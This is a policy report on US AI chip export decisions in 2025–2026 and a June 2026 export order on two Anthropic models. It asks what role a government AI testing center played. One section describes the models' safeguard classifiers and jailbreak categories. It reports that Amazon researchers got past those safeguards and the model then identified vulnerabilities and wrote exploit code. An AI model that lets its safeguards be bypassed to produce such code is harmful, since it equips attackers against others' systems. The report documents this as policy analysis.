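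Another pair of models suggests that Chinese developers don't simply use their computing power badly. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, and Epoch estimates that they used almost the same training compute, 4.8 and 4.9 × 10^24 operations. The Chinese model scored 145.8 on Epoch's index and the American one 140.8. If skill were the main reason for the lag, the American model would be expected to score higher. But this is only one pair, the margins of error overlap, and Qwen may have gained more from public benchmarks.

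GLM-5.3 is a reason not to read too much into the original training run. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits the improvement to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. Z.ai thus roughly held its place in cybersecurity for two months without a new base model. Post-training can use a lot of computing power, so this doesn't prove that chips were unimportant.

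Copying American models also makes it harder to tell how much of the lag is due to export controls. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can save much of the work of discovering how to solve hard problems. It can't copy a model before gaining access to it, so a developer that relied on distillation would trail by some months however many chips it had. Chips bought before the controls can instead hide the controls' effect. A developer with a large stock of them might keep up for several years, and its short lag would be little evidence about the controls until that stock became outdated.

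These explanations call for different data:

| Possible cause of the lag | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Chip controls | Number and type of chips used for each model, and whether the developer tried and failed to get more |
| Chips bought before the rules | Purchase dates, and how much of the training ran on older stock |
| Less money | Spending on training and research, compared with chip prices |
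| Less experienced researchers | Results of teams with similar computing power and budgets |
| Copying American models | Records of unusual use of American services, and signs of their outputs in training data |

A chip count would need to include hardware that Chinese developers rent abroad. It would also need to separate chips used for training from those used to serve customers, since a company with many users may have few chips left to train its next model.

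The center's published evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain none of the chip data. They mention that the center ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, but that is not evidence of what DeepSeek or Z.ai trained on. The GLM-5.2 report comes closest to testing another explanation for the lag by giving Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which was $105 million. A company of that size might train smaller models than OpenAI even if it could buy any chip it wanted. The center may have more information than it publishes, since the Action Plan includes it in intelligence sharing on foreign AI projects.

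BIS's license files should show when it approved particular chips for a Chinese company. They can't show smuggled chips or everything bought before the controls, and an approval doesn't prove that the buyer used the chips for training. Still, an analyst who could compare the files with the center's scores might see whether developers with more approved chips lagged less.

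## Decisions on chip sales to China

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times. It restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue, allowed sales of the much faster H200, and then tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The published accounts of these decisions name the President, the Commerce Secretary, the head of BIS, several other departments and Nvidia, but don't show the center or NIST taking part. Most of the discussion was private, so BIS may have asked the center for advice. But Commerce had promised in June 2025 that the center and BIS would coordinate, and one would most expect to see signs of that in decisions about AI chips.

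### Total processing performance

BIS mainly measures an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines the chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

As in BIS's 2024 reporting proposal, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The speed is the chip's theoretical maximum without skipping zeros. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

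The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. In April 2025, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license for export to China. So did chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimeters and a density of 2.9, so it fell short of the 2,400 TPP threshold by 32 and the 3.2 density threshold by 0.3. Nvidia had designed it for the Chinese market with these limits in mind.

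| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Ceiling in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. Bandwidth matters because the chip has to read the model's weights for each new token it produces. If a model needs 40 gigabytes of weights per token, an H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, can produce at most 100 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 120 for an H200. The H200 pulls further ahead when it serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them and calculating speed becomes the limit. Still, TPP doesn't capture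 the fact that a chip that is poor at training can be quite good at inference, the running of a finished model.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock market filing that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. The government was therefore restricting chips by measures other than TPP. It said buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Commerce also restricted AMD's MI308.

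Because of the restriction, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips (Nvidia, 2025).

In its filing, Nvidia attributes the decision only to the US government. The center, then still called the AI Safety Institute, could have measured how well an H20 runs a large model, but the public record does not appear to show whether anyone asked it to.

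The reversal came in July, when Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that month that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology, but withhold its best ones. He also tied the sales to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from their chip sales to China. He said he had first asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent.

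These reasons concern trade and market share. A 15 percent payment doesn't keep a chip out of a supercomputer, so officials had either come to see that risk as smaller or decided it was worth taking. The center's published work can't have influenced them, because its first evaluation of DeepSeek came out later, on September 30. Unpublished findings could have reached them in time, but there is no public evidence that they did.

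### The opening to the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses. He said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

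A year later, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to members of Congress in a closed session. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Teter had described Trump personally negotiating the government's cut with Huang. The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes Meeks' statement. Meeks opposes the sales, and outsiders couldn't hear the testimony, but his account fits Trump's own announcement. The White House made the decision and left BIS to put it into a regulation.

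By then the center's evaluation of DeepSeek had been public for ten weeks, so it could have informed the decision. Trump did not mention it in his stated reasons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the announcement on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 still needed a license because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

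The MI325X falls just under both limits. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit the two products Trump had named, rather than basing them on what a Chinese developer could do with the chips. In the rule, BIS says it acted to ensure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Under Secretary Kessler argued in BIS's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

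To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- Sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The total TPP of a chip model sent to China is at most half the total shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could export up to 500,000.
- The chips aren't for military or intelligence use, and no such user will have remote access to them.
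- An independent laboratory will check every shipment.

The rule also covers models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power must not transfer the weights of these models to anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS authorizes it. Read literally, this would stop such a buyer from publishing an open-weight model trained on its H200s. The restriction would be very hard to enforce by testing models, because a finished model carries no obvious trace of the chips it was trained on.

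Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they arrive. Meeks said Teter had warned the company that it had no legal way to simply hand over a share of its profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff as a workaround. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

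### What the independent laboratories check

The rule does give testers a role, but their work is different from the center's. A laboratory confirms that a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and built-in memory are no higher than the license application states. It may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. BIS's press release says the testing verifies the product's "performance and security", but under the rule the laboratory checks only technical capabilities and functions.

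The laboratory can catch a seller who ships a faster chip than the license allows. It doesn't evaluate AI models, ask what the buyer will train, or check where the chip goes after export.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It must have enough expertise to check the specifications. BIS may withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. The exporter must then find another laboratory before it can use the case-by-case policy again.

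The rule mentions neither NIST nor the center. The center tests models, not hardware, so its omission is unsurprising. The omission of NIST is more interesting because NIST routinely accredits laboratories. BIS could have required the laboratories to hold a NIST accreditation for chip testing, but it set the criteria itself and kept the power to disqualify them. This may have been quicker, since BIS had only five weeks between Trump's announcement and the rule.

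BIS also issued the rule without first publishing a draft for comment, as export law allows, so there is no public file that would contain the center's views or anyone else's.

### Who shaped the license conditions

Much more is known about how the government settled the conditions for individual licenses, because Congress questioned Nvidia about it. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary of Teter's testimony. In early 2026 Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and they sent back edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then joined a call with US agencies to present the companies' position. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of their changes.

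Semafor reported on a January call, possibly the same one, between Teter and more than a dozen officials. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays the report, Teter told them he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang and that the President wanted the matter to move quickly. The draft conditions would have required a seller to identify its cloud customers before shipping any chips and to run checks on every buyer of more than a few thousand. Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to the tens of thousands and considered the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer.

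Commerce defends the process, saying that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions directly with license applicants and that the result was a robust set of conditions that protected national security. Applicants know things that officials don't, such as which checks a data center can carry out. But Alibaba and ByteDance had a direct stake in the outcome as buyers, and they had a documented chance to comment.

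There is no comparable record for the center. BIS said that the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce sign off on the final conditions. Commerce's sign-off could involve a NIST scientist joining a call or an engineer at the center reading a draft. The records also differ because of whom Congress has questioned. Teter had to explain whom Nvidia consulted, but the public testimony and summaries don't include a similar account from the center's staff.

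The rush to approve sales would have made consultation harder anyway. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. If he is overriding Defense, Energy and State, which can appeal such decisions, an informal opinion from the center is unlikely to slow him down.

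### Approvals and deliveries

License files are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his power under the export-control statute to release some of them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 percent, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

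Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that from December 2025 to May 2026 the US approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. Together these four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military.

Far fewer chips arrived. None had by May 2026, and in July Kessler told the committee that very few had shipped. Several large Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October.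 On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that it was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### The November 2026 rule

By autumn, officials were arguing less about the H200 than about Chinese companies getting more advanced chips through other countries. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had approved action three times and that Lutnick had stalled it. According to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*, which relays more of that account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Defense Secretary, the trade representative and the National Security Adviser all favored restrictions on companies suspected of diverting chips at a November 5 meeting.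 Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with Bessent, and told the officials to go ahead. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

BIS released the remote access rule less than two weeks later. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interpreted the unusual credit to the Treasury and the National Security Council as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

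The rule requires a license for chips going to any data center worldwide that will give Chinese companies, among others, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. About 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, or almost 5,100 H20s would reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of 750 H200s. Chips also need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company receiving them is American and the seller meets reporting requirements.

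The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the reason for the rule is what people could do with models trained or run on that much computing power. Its examples include more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The center tests models for some of these dangers, so its work is more directly relevant to this rule than to the H200 decision. But BIS doesn't credit any testers in its announcement, and it is unclear how the government arrived at 12 million.

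This episode also shows a weakness in the center's position. Officially, its advice on export decisions goes through the NIST director to the Commerce Secretary. If the reporting is right, the Secretary was the main obstacle to the restriction, and other departments eventually took over the drafting. A finding that supported tighter controls would probably have had more effect at the Treasury than in the center's own department.

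### The case for selling and the case against

The administration and Nvidia have made three main arguments for selling chips to China. Lutnick argues that Chinese developers who build on American chips will become dependent on them and find it hard to switch. Trump cites money and jobs. Huang long argued that selling China less powerful chips serves national security because it discourages China from building its own, and he largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*, a retelling of Axios' reporting.

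The financial argument is the easiest to check. A 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold in its autumn quarter would raise about $600 million, although the tariff applies to the chips' declared import value, which may be lower. That is a substantial sum, but small compared with Nvidia's total revenue or the federal budget.

The dependence argument rests on a prediction about China, and the evidence so far is mostly against it. Before BIS posted the January rule, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Chinese companies wanted millions of chips, but their government limited imports to reduce its reliance on American technology. A government worried about dependence may not let its companies become dependent, even if the product is good.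 Defenders of the sales can reply that the policy had less than a year to work, and that tens of thousands of chips did get through.

Opponents object mainly to who is buying the chips and how they could be used. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that so large a share of the approved chips was for companies on the Pentagon's list, and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Meeks accused the administration of putting national security up for sale. He also said Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on where the H200s had gone after shipment. China hawks in both parties fear that the chips will strengthen China's military. In October a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to Reuters.

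Nvidia answers that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The Commerce Department points to the security requirements in the January rule. A company's presence on the Pentagon's list doesn't show that its chips will serve the Chinese military, since Tencent and Alibaba run very large civilian businesses. But the same data center can do both civilian and military work, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing.

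Commerce is also officially tasked with selling American AI abroad. Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, the Secretary selects packages of American hardware, models, applications and standards for allies and partners, and the government gives them priority access to federal financing. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025) names the heads of State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office as officials the Secretary must consult, but not NIST or the center. Since the packages include models and standards, the center could usefully test them before the government endorses them.

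The program is for allies, not China, but it gives the Secretary who oversees chip licenses a mandate to increase AI exports. The Secretary also has authority over the people who test the models.

### What model tests could add

A licensing officer can partly assess what 75,000 chips would do for Alibaba by calculating how long a training run would take. If the chips were all H200s running at 40 percent of their theoretical maximum, together they would perform about 3 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, they would need about 26 days to match the 6.6 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-5. With 10,000 chips, the number that several companies reportedly obtained, the same run would take more than six months.

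The officer still doesn't know how much better the model would be. The center could help by testing models trained with different amounts of computing power and estimating how quickly the scores rise. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in computing power added 200 points on the center's ability scale, enough to triple the odds of solving a task. Going from 10,000 to 75,000 chips for the same length of time would then add about 175 points. The American frontier was recently rising by about 54 points a month, so the extra chips would equal a little over three months of progress. If a tenfold increase added only 50 points, they would equal less than one month.

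An officer might decide the two cases quite differently. The estimate would be rough, because developers differ in skill and better training methods change the relationship, but it would be more informative than TPP alone.

Tests could also help to judge the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP. Chips with that much total performance, running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, would take about a year to perform the 9.7 × 10^24 operations that Epoch estimates were used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. The limit therefore rules out quick training of a large new model on rented chips. It is less clear whether the limit prevents a developer from improving an existing model through post-training or running one against a target. Testers could measure what a developer can achieve in each of these ways with 750 chips.

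For inference chips such as the H20, the center could let the same downloaded model attempt a hacking task once, then ten times, then a hundred, and compare the success rates. If the rate rose from 10 to 60 percent, extra inference chips would help an attacker a lot, and the rules should cover memory bandwidth as well as TPP. If the rate barely changed, the case for controlling slow chips with fast memory would be weaker, at least for hacking.

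Model tests cannot answer many of the questions in the chip debate. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that US authorities suspect of smuggling chips to China, imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors into Malaysia in November 2025, according to trade records that Bloomberg obtained. It is the job of customs officers, investigators and intelligence agencies to find out where those processors went, who really owns a data center's customer, and whether a blacklisted university is buying through a middleman.

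Testers could measure how well a model runs on a chip from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but their tests wouldn't show how many such chips China can manufacture. The argument that American sales hold back Chinese chipmaking depends heavily on that number.

### Location checks

Some of the most useful technical advice might concern how to verify chips' location. The Chip Security Act, a bill that senators introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify where they are. As introduced, the bill would put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of this requirement, send reports of diverted chips to BIS, and have the Secretary of Defense help assess further security mechanisms. Neither the bill nor the Action Plan's proposal for location checks mentions NIST or the center.

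Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that the bill's requirement couldn't be met, former staffers told Semafor. The company said that meeting it would take entirely new technology, that smugglers could easily fake the location, and that the tracking would create new openings for hackers. One former staffer said the committee had spent six months undoing what Nvidia told other offices. Others said the company relied on the fact that most congressional aides lacked the technical background to argue.

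Nvidia may be partly right. A location signal that software can forge would give BIS false confidence, and any remote feature gives attackers something else to probe. But the company also has an interest in avoiding the requirement. In August 2025, its chief security officer argued against building "backdoors and kill switches" into chips, but a chip can report its location without having a kill switch.

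Independent engineers could test most of these claims. They could install a prototype on a few hundred chips, move some of them, and have a separate team try to fake the signal or break in through it. NIST could run the test using its experience in measurement and cybersecurity, with the center's security testers acting as the attackers. Congress would then have a measured success rate to consider instead of relying on a manufacturer's assurances.

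## The June 2026 export license order on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for all users that evening. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, after the center had tested a new safeguard. There is no public sign that the center was involved in the chip decisions, but several accounts describe its role in this episode, which came mostly in the days after the order.

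### The launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

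Fable 5's protection relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A user who gets past the classifiers may only get help with those harmless requests. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

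Government testers worked on the model before its public release. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. The company doesn't say there which US offices took part. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

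The center was probably among the testers. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says the center "seems to have tested" the model days before it went offline and that its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Anthropic took the model offline three days after launch, so the test could have come just before or just after the release. The article also notes that Anthropic's system card for the models lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the center. The center may have reported its findings only within the government.

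Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two sources familiar with Amazon, who said the subject came up on a call about something else. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a report by Politico, Amazon was instead responding to the administration's request for feedback.

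Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

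If these anonymous accounts are right, Amazon's finding prompted the order but was not the only reason for it. A test of Fable 5's safeguards could resolve the concern about the bypass, but not the question of whether Anthropic had given Mythos to the wrong company.

### The letter of June 12

On Friday Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to decide what to do. According to Transformer, Politico listed Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, among the people involved in the discussions, but not Fall. The list may be incomplete, and Fall may have been consulted.

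Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent part of the day on the phone with these officials, but they disagree about almost everything else. Officials said they couldn't reach him at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeats a quotation from Politico that describes export controls as "a last resort" after hours of begging. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier warning and got a 90-minute deadline. The last two accounts are compatible, since a day of calls could have ended with a short ultimatum.

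Other officials blamed the company's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes one who complained of Anthropic's "recklessness." *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) attributes much of the breakdown to personality clashes and quotes a White House official who said "our hands were tied." The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the White House official said that dispute was unrelated.

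Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It was an is-informed letter, which binds a single company as soon as it arrives. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Until further notice, Anthropic would need a license to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

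He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic said it had so far received only verbal evidence. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", but said this order did not meet that standard. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

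### Why everyone lost access

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because export law treats releasing technology to them as an export (the "deemed export" described earlier). Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed to check every user's citizenship or residency status in real time, and it had no reliable way to do so.

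Even a passport check would have wrongly flagged some users as foreign persons. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, lawful permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons. An Indian citizen with a green card could keep using Fable 5, while a colleague on a temporary visa could not.

Many people also use a model without having an account with its developer. If a software company in Ohio builds Fable 5 into a program that checks code for its customers, Anthropic sees requests from the company but knows nothing about the programmer who typed them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies about such indirect use in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and advised them to find every internal tool and automated agent that might send data to the two models.

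The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who would otherwise have worked on a fix. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. That is possible, since the shutdown turned a dispute over foreign users into a problem for American customers. But Anthropic had a good legal reason to shut everything down, because it faced criminal penalties and had no way to sort its users that evening.

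### The two laws Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One of them, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The other is section 744.22 of BIS's regulations, the rule on military intelligence that covers China, Russia and other countries. The law firm Mayer Brown analyzed the letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published in Mondaq. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking skills gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using this rule to control access by every foreign person worldwide.

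A Chinese intelligence officer could evade the order by using an account in an American's name, which the order nominally allowed. This weakens one argument the government could make, that a narrower order would not have worked. The argument is reasonable as a point about enforcement, because such an officer would hide their identity when signing up, and a provider that can't identify its users can't exclude only the dangerous ones.

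Commerce still had the Biden administration's control on closed model weights in its regulations, though BIS wasn't enforcing it. That control applied to exports of the weights. Anthropic's customers sent prompts to a server and received answers without getting the weights, so the control would not have covered their use of the models.

### Is use through the cloud an export?

Most of the legal dispute was about whether those answers count as exports. The table shows how the lawyers who analyzed the letter thought BIS's earlier rules and opinions would treat four situations.

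| Situation | What the foreign person gets | An export under the earlier approach? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sends a controlled model's weights abroad | The whole model | Yes |
| A foreign employee in California works with the weights | The whole model | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer abroad sends a prompt and reads the answer | Text | No |
| The answer explains how to make a controlled product | That information | Possibly, for that answer |

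The letter was aimed mainly at customers who send prompts and read answers. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and the cloud industry relied on them. Mondaq also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which Congress would not need to grant if BIS already had it.

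A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that doesn't reveal the underlying technology. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users never see its weights, architecture or source code, and calls the government's position "a considerable stretch".

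The essay's best argument for Commerce is that a foreign developer may eventually acquire some of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. But BIS doesn't count the release of object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also takes many requests, so it might justify a limit on heavy users, but it is a poor reason to stop a nurse in Toronto from asking one question.

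The essay also discusses an argument for the government suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. A single answer from a model could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The user plainly receives the answer, so there would be no doubt that it was released. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

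Anthropic might also have been exempt, because the regulations don't cover software that its maker has already distributed widely. It is doubtful that a model on a private server qualifies, but that doubt helps Commerce little with Fable 5. If access gives users the software, Anthropic had already distributed it to the public, and if it doesn't, Anthropic hadn't exported it to them. Mythos 5 is different because only selected partners could use it, so Anthropic hadn't distributed it to the public.

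Several lawyers thought the order would do badly in court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at Commerce, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. He added that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

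*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an article by the export attorney Dilyn Loveless for the Centre Law Group, presents the case for the order. On this view, export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a model with dangerous hacking skills is the kind of dual-use item they exist to control. If officials believed a bypass could give those skills to foreigners, it was cautious to stop access first and examine the technical evidence later. This argument defends the decision to act quickly better than it defends the legal claim that access is an export.

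On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the company had much less reason to seek an urgent ruling. BIS's opinions on cloud services and Lutnick's letter still contradict each other, and a developer planning its next release can't be sure which position BIS would follow.

### The talks in Washington

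Anthropic and the government began negotiating at once. Lutnick and Cairncross spent hours on calls over the weekend with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, according to officials quoted anonymously in *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). On Monday, June 15, the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that meeting.

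Fall's role is slightly less certain. A person familiar with the discussions said that Fall was among the staff who led Monday's technical meetings. Three days later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that he had been holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit in France. Cairncross was holding such meetings too. The center clearly had a part in the episode by this point, but the accounts don't describe what Fall told either side.

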